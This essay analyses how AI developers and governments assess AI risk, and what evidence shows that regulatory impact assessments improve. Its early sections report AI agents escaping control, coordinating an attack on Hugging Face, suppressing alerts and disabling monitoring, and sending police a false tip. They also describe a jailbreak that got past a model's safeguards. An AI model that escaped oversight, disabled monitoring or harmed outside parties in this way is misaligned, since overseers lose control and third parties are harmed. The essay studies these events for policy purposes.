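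That doesn't prove that OpenAI had underrated GPT-5.6. An unreleased OpenAI model also took part, and one successful attack doesn't show that a model can break into many well-protected systems. METR also found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone. If so, testing one agent at a time could measure that agent accurately and still underestimate what hundreds could do together.

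### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's response

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

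OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the ones he considers dangerous.

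OpenAI's point about other companies has some support. In the same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several developers were investigating similar incidents, and cites a news report that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip. But escapes by other developers' agents wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances about its own tests any more accurate. Using a competitor as the baseline for risk has the same weakness.

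Whether the attack was foreseeable is harder to settle. One of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Hindsight can make a danger seem more obvious than it was, so the best evidence is what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI's technical report describes unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. These events strengthen California's case, at least for the claim that OpenAI should have expected some kind of breach, but they don't show that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company together.

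METR's investigation doesn't provide enough evidence on its own to judge OpenAI's conduct. Its scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR said the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

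The attack led OpenAI to change its practices. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in August that the company would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, closed gaps in monitoring and required an alignment evaluation before anyone could use the model internally. Unlike a department that skips a review, OpenAI had to respond within weeks to a failure that another company had discovered.

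Isolation can also fail for much simpler reasons. In July, Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, reported that it had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and OpenAI says its model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the simulation. This is very weak evidence about whether the model would try to escape, but it is evidence against any claim that outside tests are safely isolated.

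### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

None of these incidents became a catastrophe, which is good evidence against very high estimates of the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in three each year, ten years without one would happen less than 2% of the time. But ten such years would do little to distinguish an annual chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred, because they would happen about 99% of the time in the first case and about 90% in the second. Ruling out an annual chance above one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

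Near misses can provide more information because there are more of them. Suppose 80 losses of control, about the number California alleges, have occurred without causing a catastrophe. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, each could still have had as much as a 3.7% chance of causing one. Even if the chance were only 1%, another 80 incidents would be slightly more likely than not to include a catastrophe.

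Real incidents are neither independent nor equally dangerous. Many were probably trivial, so the calculation is probably too pessimistic about the next trivial incident and too optimistic about the next serious one. More capable models could also do more damage when they escape, so a good record with older models might not last. And a harmless outcome doesn't always mean that the developer's safeguards worked, since Hugging Face, not the developer, stopped the July attack.

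A better estimate would require a full list of incidents, showing how serious each one was and what stopped it. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of.

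## Governments' own assessments of AI

Governments also assess AI by testing developers' models, estimating the effects of AI laws and checking the AI systems their own agencies use. California wants OpenAI to disclose more about its incidents, but governments sometimes disclose less than the companies they oversee.

### What government testers publish

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), test safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic has described how their teams used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into one that worked across a wide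 range of requests.

CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, has published detailed results for Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The comparison gave readers a baseline, and other researchers could download the open-weight models to check some of the results. NIST also lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

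The British institute is more open about its methods than about individual models. It gives away its testing software, and its December 2025 report on trends described a comparison with a proper baseline, novices who had only the internet. Novices with AI were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. But the report covered more than 30 models without naming them, so a reader can't use it to check any particular system card.

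In June 2026, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume them, and in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) he praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which both came out after the reported instruction. But a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses is politically easy to publish. Reports on unreleased American models would be more useful, because outsiders can't test those models themselves.

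### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyberattack abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The testing process would set a threshold above which the government would call a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

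Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, saying the researchers had only got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic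 tested could write the same code.

Anthropic's comparison is the kind of baseline a risk analysis needs, but the company had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison also covers only what the researchers had produced so far. If the method could have unlocked harder tasks, weaker models' ability to do the easy ones would be little reassurance.

The US government appears to have published no risk analysis that could settle this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had not released the directive, the reason for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Commerce's letter gave no details of its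 concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence.

| What a reader would need to know | What the government disclosed | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Unnamed officials' comments to reporters | A description of what the method produced |
| The baseline | Nothing | Tests on at least eight other models |
| Why it was safe to restore access | A post by the Commerce Secretary, and a letter that Reuters saw | A new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases |

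Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his post that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. This statement gives no idea of how large the risk had been or how much it had fallen. Anthropic's 99% figure is more informative, but it applies to only one method, not to others that attackers might find.

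Commerce may also have had less disruptive options. Anthropic built the new filter in about two weeks, and the government could perhaps have asked for it while the model stayed available. Whether that was realistic depends on what happened on a phone call, which is disputed. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes.

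Officials seem to have had no finished standard to apply, since the new threshold wasn't due until August. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the system "almost vibes-based". Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is public. If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. CAISI and Commerce could both be right, because strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

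An emergency can justify acting first and publishing the analysis later. But by July, Commerce had lifted the controls and Anthropic had blocked the method, so the security argument for saying nothing was much weaker. By comparison, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

The government's next intervention is better evidence that its reviews affect decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. This is a rare case where we know both the original plan and how it changed, but we don't know what analysis, if any, led to the government's request.

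### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even companies involved in the process were "essentially relying on memory" of the framework's contents.

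Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework, which it said covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open-weight models is strange in one respect, because nobody can recall them after release, so assessing them beforehand matters more than it does for closed models of the same ability.

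Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework and related records in August under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. In its *Complaint* (2026), it said it wanted only the rules, the participants and the legal authority, not the classified benchmarks or threshold. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

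The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice.
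- A seven-page draft executive order, dated May 24, is the only record it cited on the framework's legal authority. The draft is older than both the final order and the framework.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, identify the trusted partners that AI companies could give early access to.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. In August, an unnamed White House official defended the secrecy by saying that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would broadcast them. Officials may have since classified some or all of the framework, but it is harder to see why they couldn't release a single sentence of it.

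None of the 30 records is described as a risk assessment of a model, but Protect Democracy hadn't asked for one. The list therefore doesn't show whether the government made a private assessment before it acted against Anthropic.

Adam Conner argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these steps amount to a licensing system. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. A formal licensing rule with large economic effects would normally need an RIA and OIRA review, but a private letter and a voluntary framework don't.

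### Impact assessments of Europe's AI rules

The European Commission published a full impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The assessment compared several kinds of law, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, with a baseline of no new legislation. It preferred binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its price, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

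The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion in December 2020. The Commission revised it substantially and got a positive opinion in March 2021. The scrutiny was real, but the decision was already partly settled. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she became the Commission's president, and the Commission had proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in a February 2020 white paper. The assessment could still affect the details, as American RIAs often do.

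The rules that matter most for frontier developers are the obligations for general-purpose models, which the European Parliament and the member states added during negotiations after the 2021 proposal. The Commission's assessment therefore didn't estimate what those obligations would cost or achieve, and the Board doesn't review lawmakers' amendments.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act and delay its requirements for high-risk systems. This time it published a staff working document but no full impact assessment. It presented the changes as targeted simplification, which is a fair reason for a shorter analysis of minor corrections, but a long delay is a bigger decision. A full assessment would have had to compare companies' savings from the delay with the harm the rules would have prevented during it, and the Board would have reviewed that assessment.

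### Agencies' assessments of the AI they use

Agencies have less excuse for secrecy about ordinary systems, such as software that sorts benefit claims, but many haven't assessed them. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were in the public register of algorithms. Some were still experiments, where a missing assessment matters less. But the organisations supplied the information themselves, so the actual figures could be worse.

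US federal agencies must assess "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Under a 2025 OMB memo, they had until April 2026 to test these systems, write an impact assessment covering the purpose, expected benefits, data and risks, and have someone who didn't help develop the system review the assessment. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. When an earlier, similar policy took effect in December 2024, agencies got extensions for most of the systems they had identified as affecting rights or safety.

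Congress's auditor found a more basic fault in another set of American assessments, of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. None of them measured both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be. A 1% chance of a harm costing $1 billion is as bad, on average, as a 50% chance of one costing $20 million, but a reader who knows only the costs would think the first was 50 times worse. Part of the problem was that the agencies had only 90 days, but the auditor put much of the blame on the Department of Homeland Security, whose guidance hadn't fully covered this step. Agencies could therefore follow the guidance and still produce assessments that didn't help anyone decide which risks to tackle first.

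Canada has tried to make such assessments more uniform with a scored questionnaire. Departments must complete it before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, and they must publish the results. The score puts the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for its precautions, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. A score of 55% would then fall below 50%, moving the system from the third level to the second.

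This rewards precautions, which is sensible if they work. But the department answers the questions about its own system, and can earn points for having a process without showing that it catches errors. An auditor could test the precautions by checking whether systems that had dropped a level made fewer mistakes than similar systems that hadn't.

### Which parts of an assessment need to be secret

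There are good reasons for some secrecy about frontier models. Criminals could copy an attack method, developers could train their models on leaked test questions, and companies won't share customer lists if competitors can read them. Officials may also give franker advice if they don't expect it to be published. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticises the White House's secrecy, finds it understandable that some test details should stay classified.

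None of these reasons covers a whole assessment.

| What the government may need to protect | What it could still publish |
|---|---|
| The steps of an attack | How severe it was, and whether weaker models could do the same |
| Test questions | The kinds of ability tested and the baseline |
| Names from companies' customer lists | The criteria for choosing trusted partners |
| Officials' drafts and advice | The final rules, their legal basis and the main alternatives |

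For Fable 5, the government could have published a page stating what it thought the method made possible, which models it had compared Fable 5 with and why a narrower restriction would not have been enough. That would have given attackers little help, especially after Anthropic had described the incident. Protecting officials' candour is also a poor reason to withhold the final framework, because the framework contains the outcome of their deliberations. Companies had already seen a draft, so the secrecy mainly kept the framework from the public, Congress and smaller developers.

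The threshold is a harder case because publishing it might show foreign intelligence services which abilities the government can detect, and could let a developer aim just below it. But if the threshold is secret, nobody outside government can tell whether officials have moved it to favour one company or punish another. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a dated digital fingerprint of the document that sets the threshold. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered it. An inspector with security clearance could then check that officials had applied the same threshold to every company.

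## Statistical studies of what improved government assessments

Publishing an assessment lets outsiders judge it but doesn't guarantee its quality. Mercatus scored 130 American RIAs, all of them public, and the scores varied widely. Economists have used that variation to look for procedures associated with better analysis.

The main difficulty is that agencies choose many of these procedures themselves. An agency that cares about a rule may both consult widely and analyse it carefully, so consultation and careful analysis will be correlated even if consulting doesn't improve the analysis. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as the size of a rule, but not for how much the agency cared.

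### Consulting before the proposal

Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, combined the Mercatus scores with new data on how agencies had prepared each rule. They recorded whether the agency had done any of the following:

- asked the public for comments or information before proposing the rule
- consulted state and local governments
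- used an expert advisory committee
- held public meetings with stakeholders
- promised to hold public hearings on the proposal later.

They also recorded how many days OIRA spent reviewing the proposal and whether OIRA's head was appointed by the president or acting. They used several statistical methods to see which of these factors were associated with higher scores.

RIAs tended to be better when the agency had asked for comments early or consulted state and local governments. They also seemed better when the agency had used an advisory committee, but only under some methods. They were worse when the agency had held public meetings. The main results don't include promised hearings.

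The Mercatus Center's summary of the paper describes cases that suggest how early consultation could help. The Department of Energy has a policy of asking for comments on its analysis before it proposes an efficiency standard. When it did this for refrigerators and freezers, the comments led it to collect more data on engineering and costs and to revise some of its estimates.

Colorado worked with the US Forest Service on a 2008 rule about forest land without roads. The service compared its proposal with two baselines, the existing federal rule and the local plans that would apply if a court overturned that rule.

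These cases make a causal link more believable, but Ellig and Fike picked them because consultation had helped, so the cases don't show how often it helps. The Department of Energy is also unusual because all but one of its rules in the Report Card were efficiency standards. Its good scores could come from the law that sets out what it must weigh, from early comments, or from both.

The result for public meetings may not mean that meetings do harm, since agencies might hold them mostly for contentious rules or to present a plan they have already settled on. Ellig and Fike still recommend that agencies consult stakeholders and experts before proposing a rule. Their data give more support for doing this through written comments or talks with state governments than through public meetings.

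### Review by OIRA

RIAs were also better when OIRA reviewed the proposal for longer. Each extra day of review was associated with a smaller improvement than the previous one, but the relationship remained positive for all but one rule in the sample.

This link could understate the benefit of review if reviewers hold on to poor analyses for longer, but it could also overstate the benefit if they spend longer on big rules, which agencies analyse more thoroughly anyway.

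Comparing drafts from before and after a review gives more direct evidence. When the FDA proposed graphic warning labels for cigarette packets, it made two major improvements to its RIA during OIRA's review. It added an uncertainty analysis, in which it acknowledged that the benefits might be zero. It also compared the cost-effectiveness of the different versions of the rule. Both changes gave readers information they needed to judge the proposal, and the first went against the agency's interest in having the rule accepted.

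OIRA's influence within the government may matter as well as the time it spends on reviews. RIAs averaged 9.5 out of 20 when OIRA had an acting head and 10.9 when it had an appointed one. Ellig suggests that an acting head has less influence with the president and so finds it harder to send rules back. Under acting heads, agencies did worse on alternatives and benefits but not clearly worse on costs, which is surprising if OIRA's main job is to make agencies notice costs. Agencies also disclosed less about their data and models and explained less about how they had used the analysis.

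However, the comparison depends heavily on two gaps between appointed heads, one early in the Obama administration and one from August 2012 to June 2013. An earlier study by Ellig and two colleagues, which used data only up to 2010, found no drop in quality during the first gap. The result may therefore come largely from the second gap, which included a presidential election. Ellig controlled for the year and for last-minute rules, but something else about those ten months could still explain the lower scores.

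### Priorities, haste and deadlines

In the same Report Card paper, Ellig tested many other features of the 130 rules. He ran four versions of the main test, which varied in statistical method and in how they adjusted for agency or type of rule. The table gives some of the results. Its point figures come from the only version that measures differences directly in points.

| Feature of the rule | Difference in score, out of 20 | Versions in which it was significant at the 5% level |
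|---|---|---|
| Last-minute rule under Bush | About −3 | 4 of 4 |
| Effect of over $1 billion a year | +1.8 | 4 of 4 |
| Possible last-minute rule under Obama, cleared after June 1, 2012 | −2.2 | 2 of 4 |
| Acting head of OIRA | −1.4 | 2 of 4 |
| Presidential priority | +1.0 | 1 of 4 |
| Deadline set by Congress | −0.5 | None |
| Deadline set by a court | +0.5 | None |

Haste has the most consistent link with poor analysis. In 2008 the White House told agencies that any rule they wanted to finish under Bush had to clear OIRA by June 1. Last-minute rules scored badly whether or not they met that deadline. Obama's agencies also had reason to hurry in 2012, because they didn't know whether he would be re-elected. Among the rules they might have had to rush out if he lost, those that cleared OIRA after June 1 scored 7.9 on average, compared with 10.7 for most of his other rules.

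Ellig offers several explanations. Agencies may have rushed the work, and earlier research found that OIRA's reviews are shorter when many rules arrive at once. Senior officials may also have made the main decisions before the analysis was complete, which would give analysts little reason to do it well. Extra time would help with rushed work and short reviews, but not with decisions made before the analysis is complete.

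The link between presidential priorities and better analysis is too unstable to rely on. Rules that carried out a president's main policies had better analysis of alternatives and benefits, but not of the problem or the costs.

Deadlines seem to worsen RIAs only when they are very short. Ellig and Christopher Conover found worse RIAs for homeland security and health care rules that agencies issued as "interim final" rules, where a very short deadline coincided with direction from the president. A court deadline can cause a different problem if it comes with a settlement that fixes what the rule must contain, because the agency can then only write the RIA to justify the settlement.

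Agencies also seem to respond to specific instructions. Circular A-4 requires a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year, and those rules scored 3.4 out of 5 for how they handled uncertainty about benefits, compared with 2.3 for smaller rules. But agencies may take more care over larger rules anyway. After Ellig allowed for other factors, the difference between larger and smaller rules was clearly significant only for uncertainty about the problem.

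The energy efficiency standards provide a better test because the same analysts did well on some questions and badly on others, which a general difference in care or skill can't easily explain. These RIAs averaged between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5 for alternatives, benefits and costs, well above most agencies, but only 1.6 for showing that a problem existed, which was below most agencies. The law requires the department to weigh savings and economic effects but doesn't require it to prove that buyers are making a mistake. The department often just assumed that buyers undervalue future energy savings.

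All these regressions are weakened by estimating many effects from few rules. Ellig's main test, which includes separate terms for each agency, estimates 40 effects from 130 rules, or about three rules per effect. He tested 26 features besides the agencies, and even if none mattered, we would expect one or two to look significant at the 5% level by chance. The results for haste deserve more confidence because they recur across methods and under two presidents.

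### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, provides the closest thing to a natural experiment. Because it is an independent agency, presidents did not require it to write RIAs or submit rules to OIRA during this period. But courts had interpreted its governing laws as requiring it to weigh costs and benefits.

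In July 2011, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have made companies include some candidates nominated by shareholders in the voting material for board elections. The judges found that the SEC had failed to estimate companies' costs despite available evidence, and had used inconsistent estimates of how often shareholders would use the rule. The decision is useful to researchers because it surprised many lawyers, so the SEC is unlikely to have improved its work in anticipation.

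The SEC responded in March 2012 with new guidance modelled on Clinton's order and Circular A-4. The SEC told staff to explain why a rule was needed, define a baseline, discuss reasonable alternatives and analyse costs and benefits. It also involved economists in rulemaking from the start, and its number of economists with doctorates rose from 30 in 2011 to 73 in 2015.

*Public Interest Comment on The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's Request for Information* (Ellig 2020) includes a study that applied the Report Card questions to seven SEC rules from before the guidance and seven from after it.

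| | Before (2010–11) | After (2013–15) | Executive agencies (2008–13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 20 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| Baseline, out of 5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Explaining how the analysis was used, out of 5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Explaining the role of net benefits, out of 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The SEC's total score rose by 3.9 points. To check whether this was part of a general improvement, Ellig compared it with the change at other agencies, a method called difference-in-differences. The other agencies' scores had barely changed. After controlling for factors such as rule length and the number of public comments, he estimated that the SEC had improved by 4.9 points.

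The samples are tiny, but the two groups' scores hardly overlap. The earlier rules scored between 3 and 6, and five of the seven later ones scored 7 or more. Another weakness is that Ellig scored the later rules himself and knew which period they came from. His data on other agencies also cover only rules proposed up to 2013, whereas six of the seven later SEC rules date from 2014 or 2015. These problems might change the estimated size of the improvement, but probably not the conclusion that there was one.

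The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The SEC published three of the earlier rules after the court's decision but before the guidance, and they scored 5, 6 and 3, about the same as the rules before them. That could mean the guidance and the new economists caused the improvement, though the SEC may have nearly finished those three rules when the court ruled. The SEC had also lost similar cases in 2005 and 2009 without any lasting improvement, so losing in court wasn't enough by itself.

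But the guidance wasn't really independent of the court, because the SEC said it was responding to its court defeats, questions from Congress and criticism by auditors. Pressure from the court and Congress probably led the SEC to change its instructions and staffing, which then improved the analysis. Evidence from one agency can't show whether the same guidance would have worked without the threat of another defeat.

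The later analyses improved in substance, not just in their headings. The highest-scoring one, with 13 points, covered money market funds, which had let investors withdraw at a fixed price of $1 a share even when the shares were worth slightly less. The SEC's economists studied a fund that collapsed in 2008 and found that reforms made in 2010 would not have saved it. The SEC then decided which funds most needed the new restrictions, and left out those that invest mainly in government debt because the benefit would have been small.

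The scores overstate how much the baselines improved. Most of the earlier analyses barely mentioned a baseline. The later ones described current rules and market conditions, but only one included an attempt to project how the market would develop without the new rule, and that projection covered only paperwork.

### Better analysis and the risk of losing in court

If courts push agencies towards better analysis, rules with good RIAs should be more likely to survive in court. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) tested this on 126 rules that agencies proposed from 2008 to 2013 and later finalised. Courts overturned at least part of 23 of them.

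Overall, RIA quality had no clear link with how a rule fared in court. But among the 53 rules for which the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each extra point of quality was associated with a chance of defeat about 3.7 percentage points lower. For the other 73 rules, there was no clear link. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that judges examine an analysis more closely when the agency says it relied on the analysis.

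An agency with a good RIA therefore has a reason to explain how it used the analysis, but one with a very poor RIA (5 points or fewer) seems more likely to lose in court if it does so. This fits the idea that agencies say little about their use of analysis because they fear lawsuits.

The evidence is fairly weak. The main test estimates 25 effects from 23 court defeats, and its key result is barely statistically significant, although Carrigan and colleagues got similar results with fewer factors in the model. Courts may also have overturned some of the rules for reasons unrelated to the RIA.

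Several scholars worry that court review makes RIAs more defensive, because lawyers want a document that will help win a case and may prefer to hide its weak points. Two argue that the SEC greatly overstated the costs of a rule on minerals from conflict zones because it felt obliged to produce a number. Carrigan and colleagues also found that rules were less likely to lose in court when they had a longer preamble, the explanation that comes before the text of the rule. The average preamble was already about 60,000 words long. Longer preambles may contain better reasons, but an agency's lawyers could easily conclude that a longer one is safer regardless.

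An agency's honesty about its estimates can count against it in court. In 2012 an appeals court struck down the FDA's cigarette labels, partly because the agency's own estimates gave so little sign that the labels would reduce smoking. But Carrigan and colleagues cite research on cases in which judges looked favourably on agencies that had acknowledged the limits of their analysis.

Ellig concludes from the SEC study that court review is more likely to improve analysis than to distort it. The money market rule supports this view, but the scores are poor evidence against defensive writing, because an analysis that hides its weaknesses well could score higher than one that admits them.

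### Reviewers who can send work back

Courts act after a rule is final, when an agency would have to start again to improve its analysis. A reviewer who sees a draft can ask for changes sooner. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee has reviewed 122 assessments under the 2023 framework, and 6 of them ended with a red rating.

| Stage | Share of the 122 assessments |
|---|---|
| Green on first submission | 70% |
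| Sent back with an initial review notice | 28% |
| Red at once, because the department had already published | 2% |
| Green after the whole process | 95% |

About 31 assessments therefore failed as first drafts but later passed. Roughly nine in ten of the assessments that the committee sent back with a notice eventually passed.

Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. A department that knows it can resubmit may first send in an unfinished draft, which could be worse than what it would have published without a committee. The committee also tells the department what is wrong and then marks the new version itself, so the department can pass by fixing the listed faults even if others remain.

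The Regulatory Policy Committee's *15 years of Independent Scrutiny of Government Regulation* (2024) gives examples of assessments whose content clearly improved after review. In one, the government wanted energy companies to print a scannable code on household bills but had given too little evidence for including small suppliers. After the committee objected, the department calculated that small firms would bear 3.2% of the costs although they had only 0.2% of the market. The new figures showed that the government could exempt them and keep nearly all the benefits.

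Final ratings are also a poor measure of whether departments improved. The notices that the committee introduced in 2015 let departments fix a bad draft before it got a red rating, which could explain why there were no red ratings from 2016 to 2020. The number of first drafts that fail is a better measure.

A bill can go ahead even if the committee gives its assessment a red rating. The committee has asked for a rule requiring ministers to justify to Parliament any decision to proceed without an adequate assessment. It gave a red rating to the assessment of a bill that would have made many laws inherited from the European Union expire automatically. The government later dropped the automatic expiry, but the committee says its opinion wasn't necessarily the reason.

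The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board can also send impact assessments back, as it did with the one for the AI Act. The board's objections clearly led to changes in the document, but one case can't show how often that happens or what the Commission would have written if it had not expected a review.

### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The table rates the evidence that each feature improves the written assessment. Evidence that any of these features changed decisions is much weaker and comes mostly from single cases.

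| Feature | Main evidence | Strength | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who can send drafts back | About 31 British assessments moved from fail to pass; the FDA added an uncertainty analysis during OIRA's review | Strong that documents change, moderate that they end up better than they would have been with no reviewer | Box-ticking |
| Court review with new guidance and more economists | SEC scores nearly doubled | Fairly strong for the whole package, weak for any one part | Box-ticking and missing baseline |
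| Enough time before a political deadline | Last-minute rules scored about 2 to 3 points lower | Moderate; the link is consistent but the cause is unclear | Box-ticking and perhaps post-hoc justification |
| Specific questions set by law or guidance | Energy standards scored well on what the law asked about and badly on the problem | Moderate | Box-ticking |
| Public comment on the analysis before the proposal | Higher scores in Ellig and Fike; revised estimates for refrigerators | Moderate | Post-hoc justification and unverifiable claims |
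| Longer review by OIRA | Higher scores, with diminishing returns | Weak to moderate | Box-ticking |
| Consulting state and local governments | Higher scores; two baselines in the Colorado case | Weak to moderate | Missing baseline |
| An appointed head of the oversight body | Scores 1.4 points higher, but few changes of leadership to compare | Weak to moderate | Box-ticking and unverifiable claims |
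| Expert advisory committees | Higher scores under some statistical methods only | Weak | Box-ticking, by suggesting alternatives |
| Public meetings with stakeholders | Lower scores | No evidence of benefit | None shown |

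## Which of these features AI assessments now have

The feature with the best evidence behind it is a reviewer who can send back a poor draft. The three American state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, do not provide for one. They let a developer assess its own model and release it without anyone else's approval. The European Commission can demand changes, but mostly after a model has reached the market.

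John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules could. The three laws share much of their wording, so their differences are easy to find.

### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) fall on "large" developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trained an equally capable model and published its weights would have to report little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

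A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and risks from its internal use of models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders were involved, all of which can go in a system card. Since the developer may publish these on the day of release, the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to see the assessment before the decision to release the model.

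Assessments of internal use get even less scrutiny. The developer sends a summary of them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, and the public can't obtain the summary under the state's records law. The risks of internal use aren't minor. According to Boone, California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own report in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

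The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and breaking the developer's own framework, but not poor analysis. For example, a developer that promises to consult experts about chemical weapons, consults three, and reports this accurately has kept its promise, even if three is far too few.

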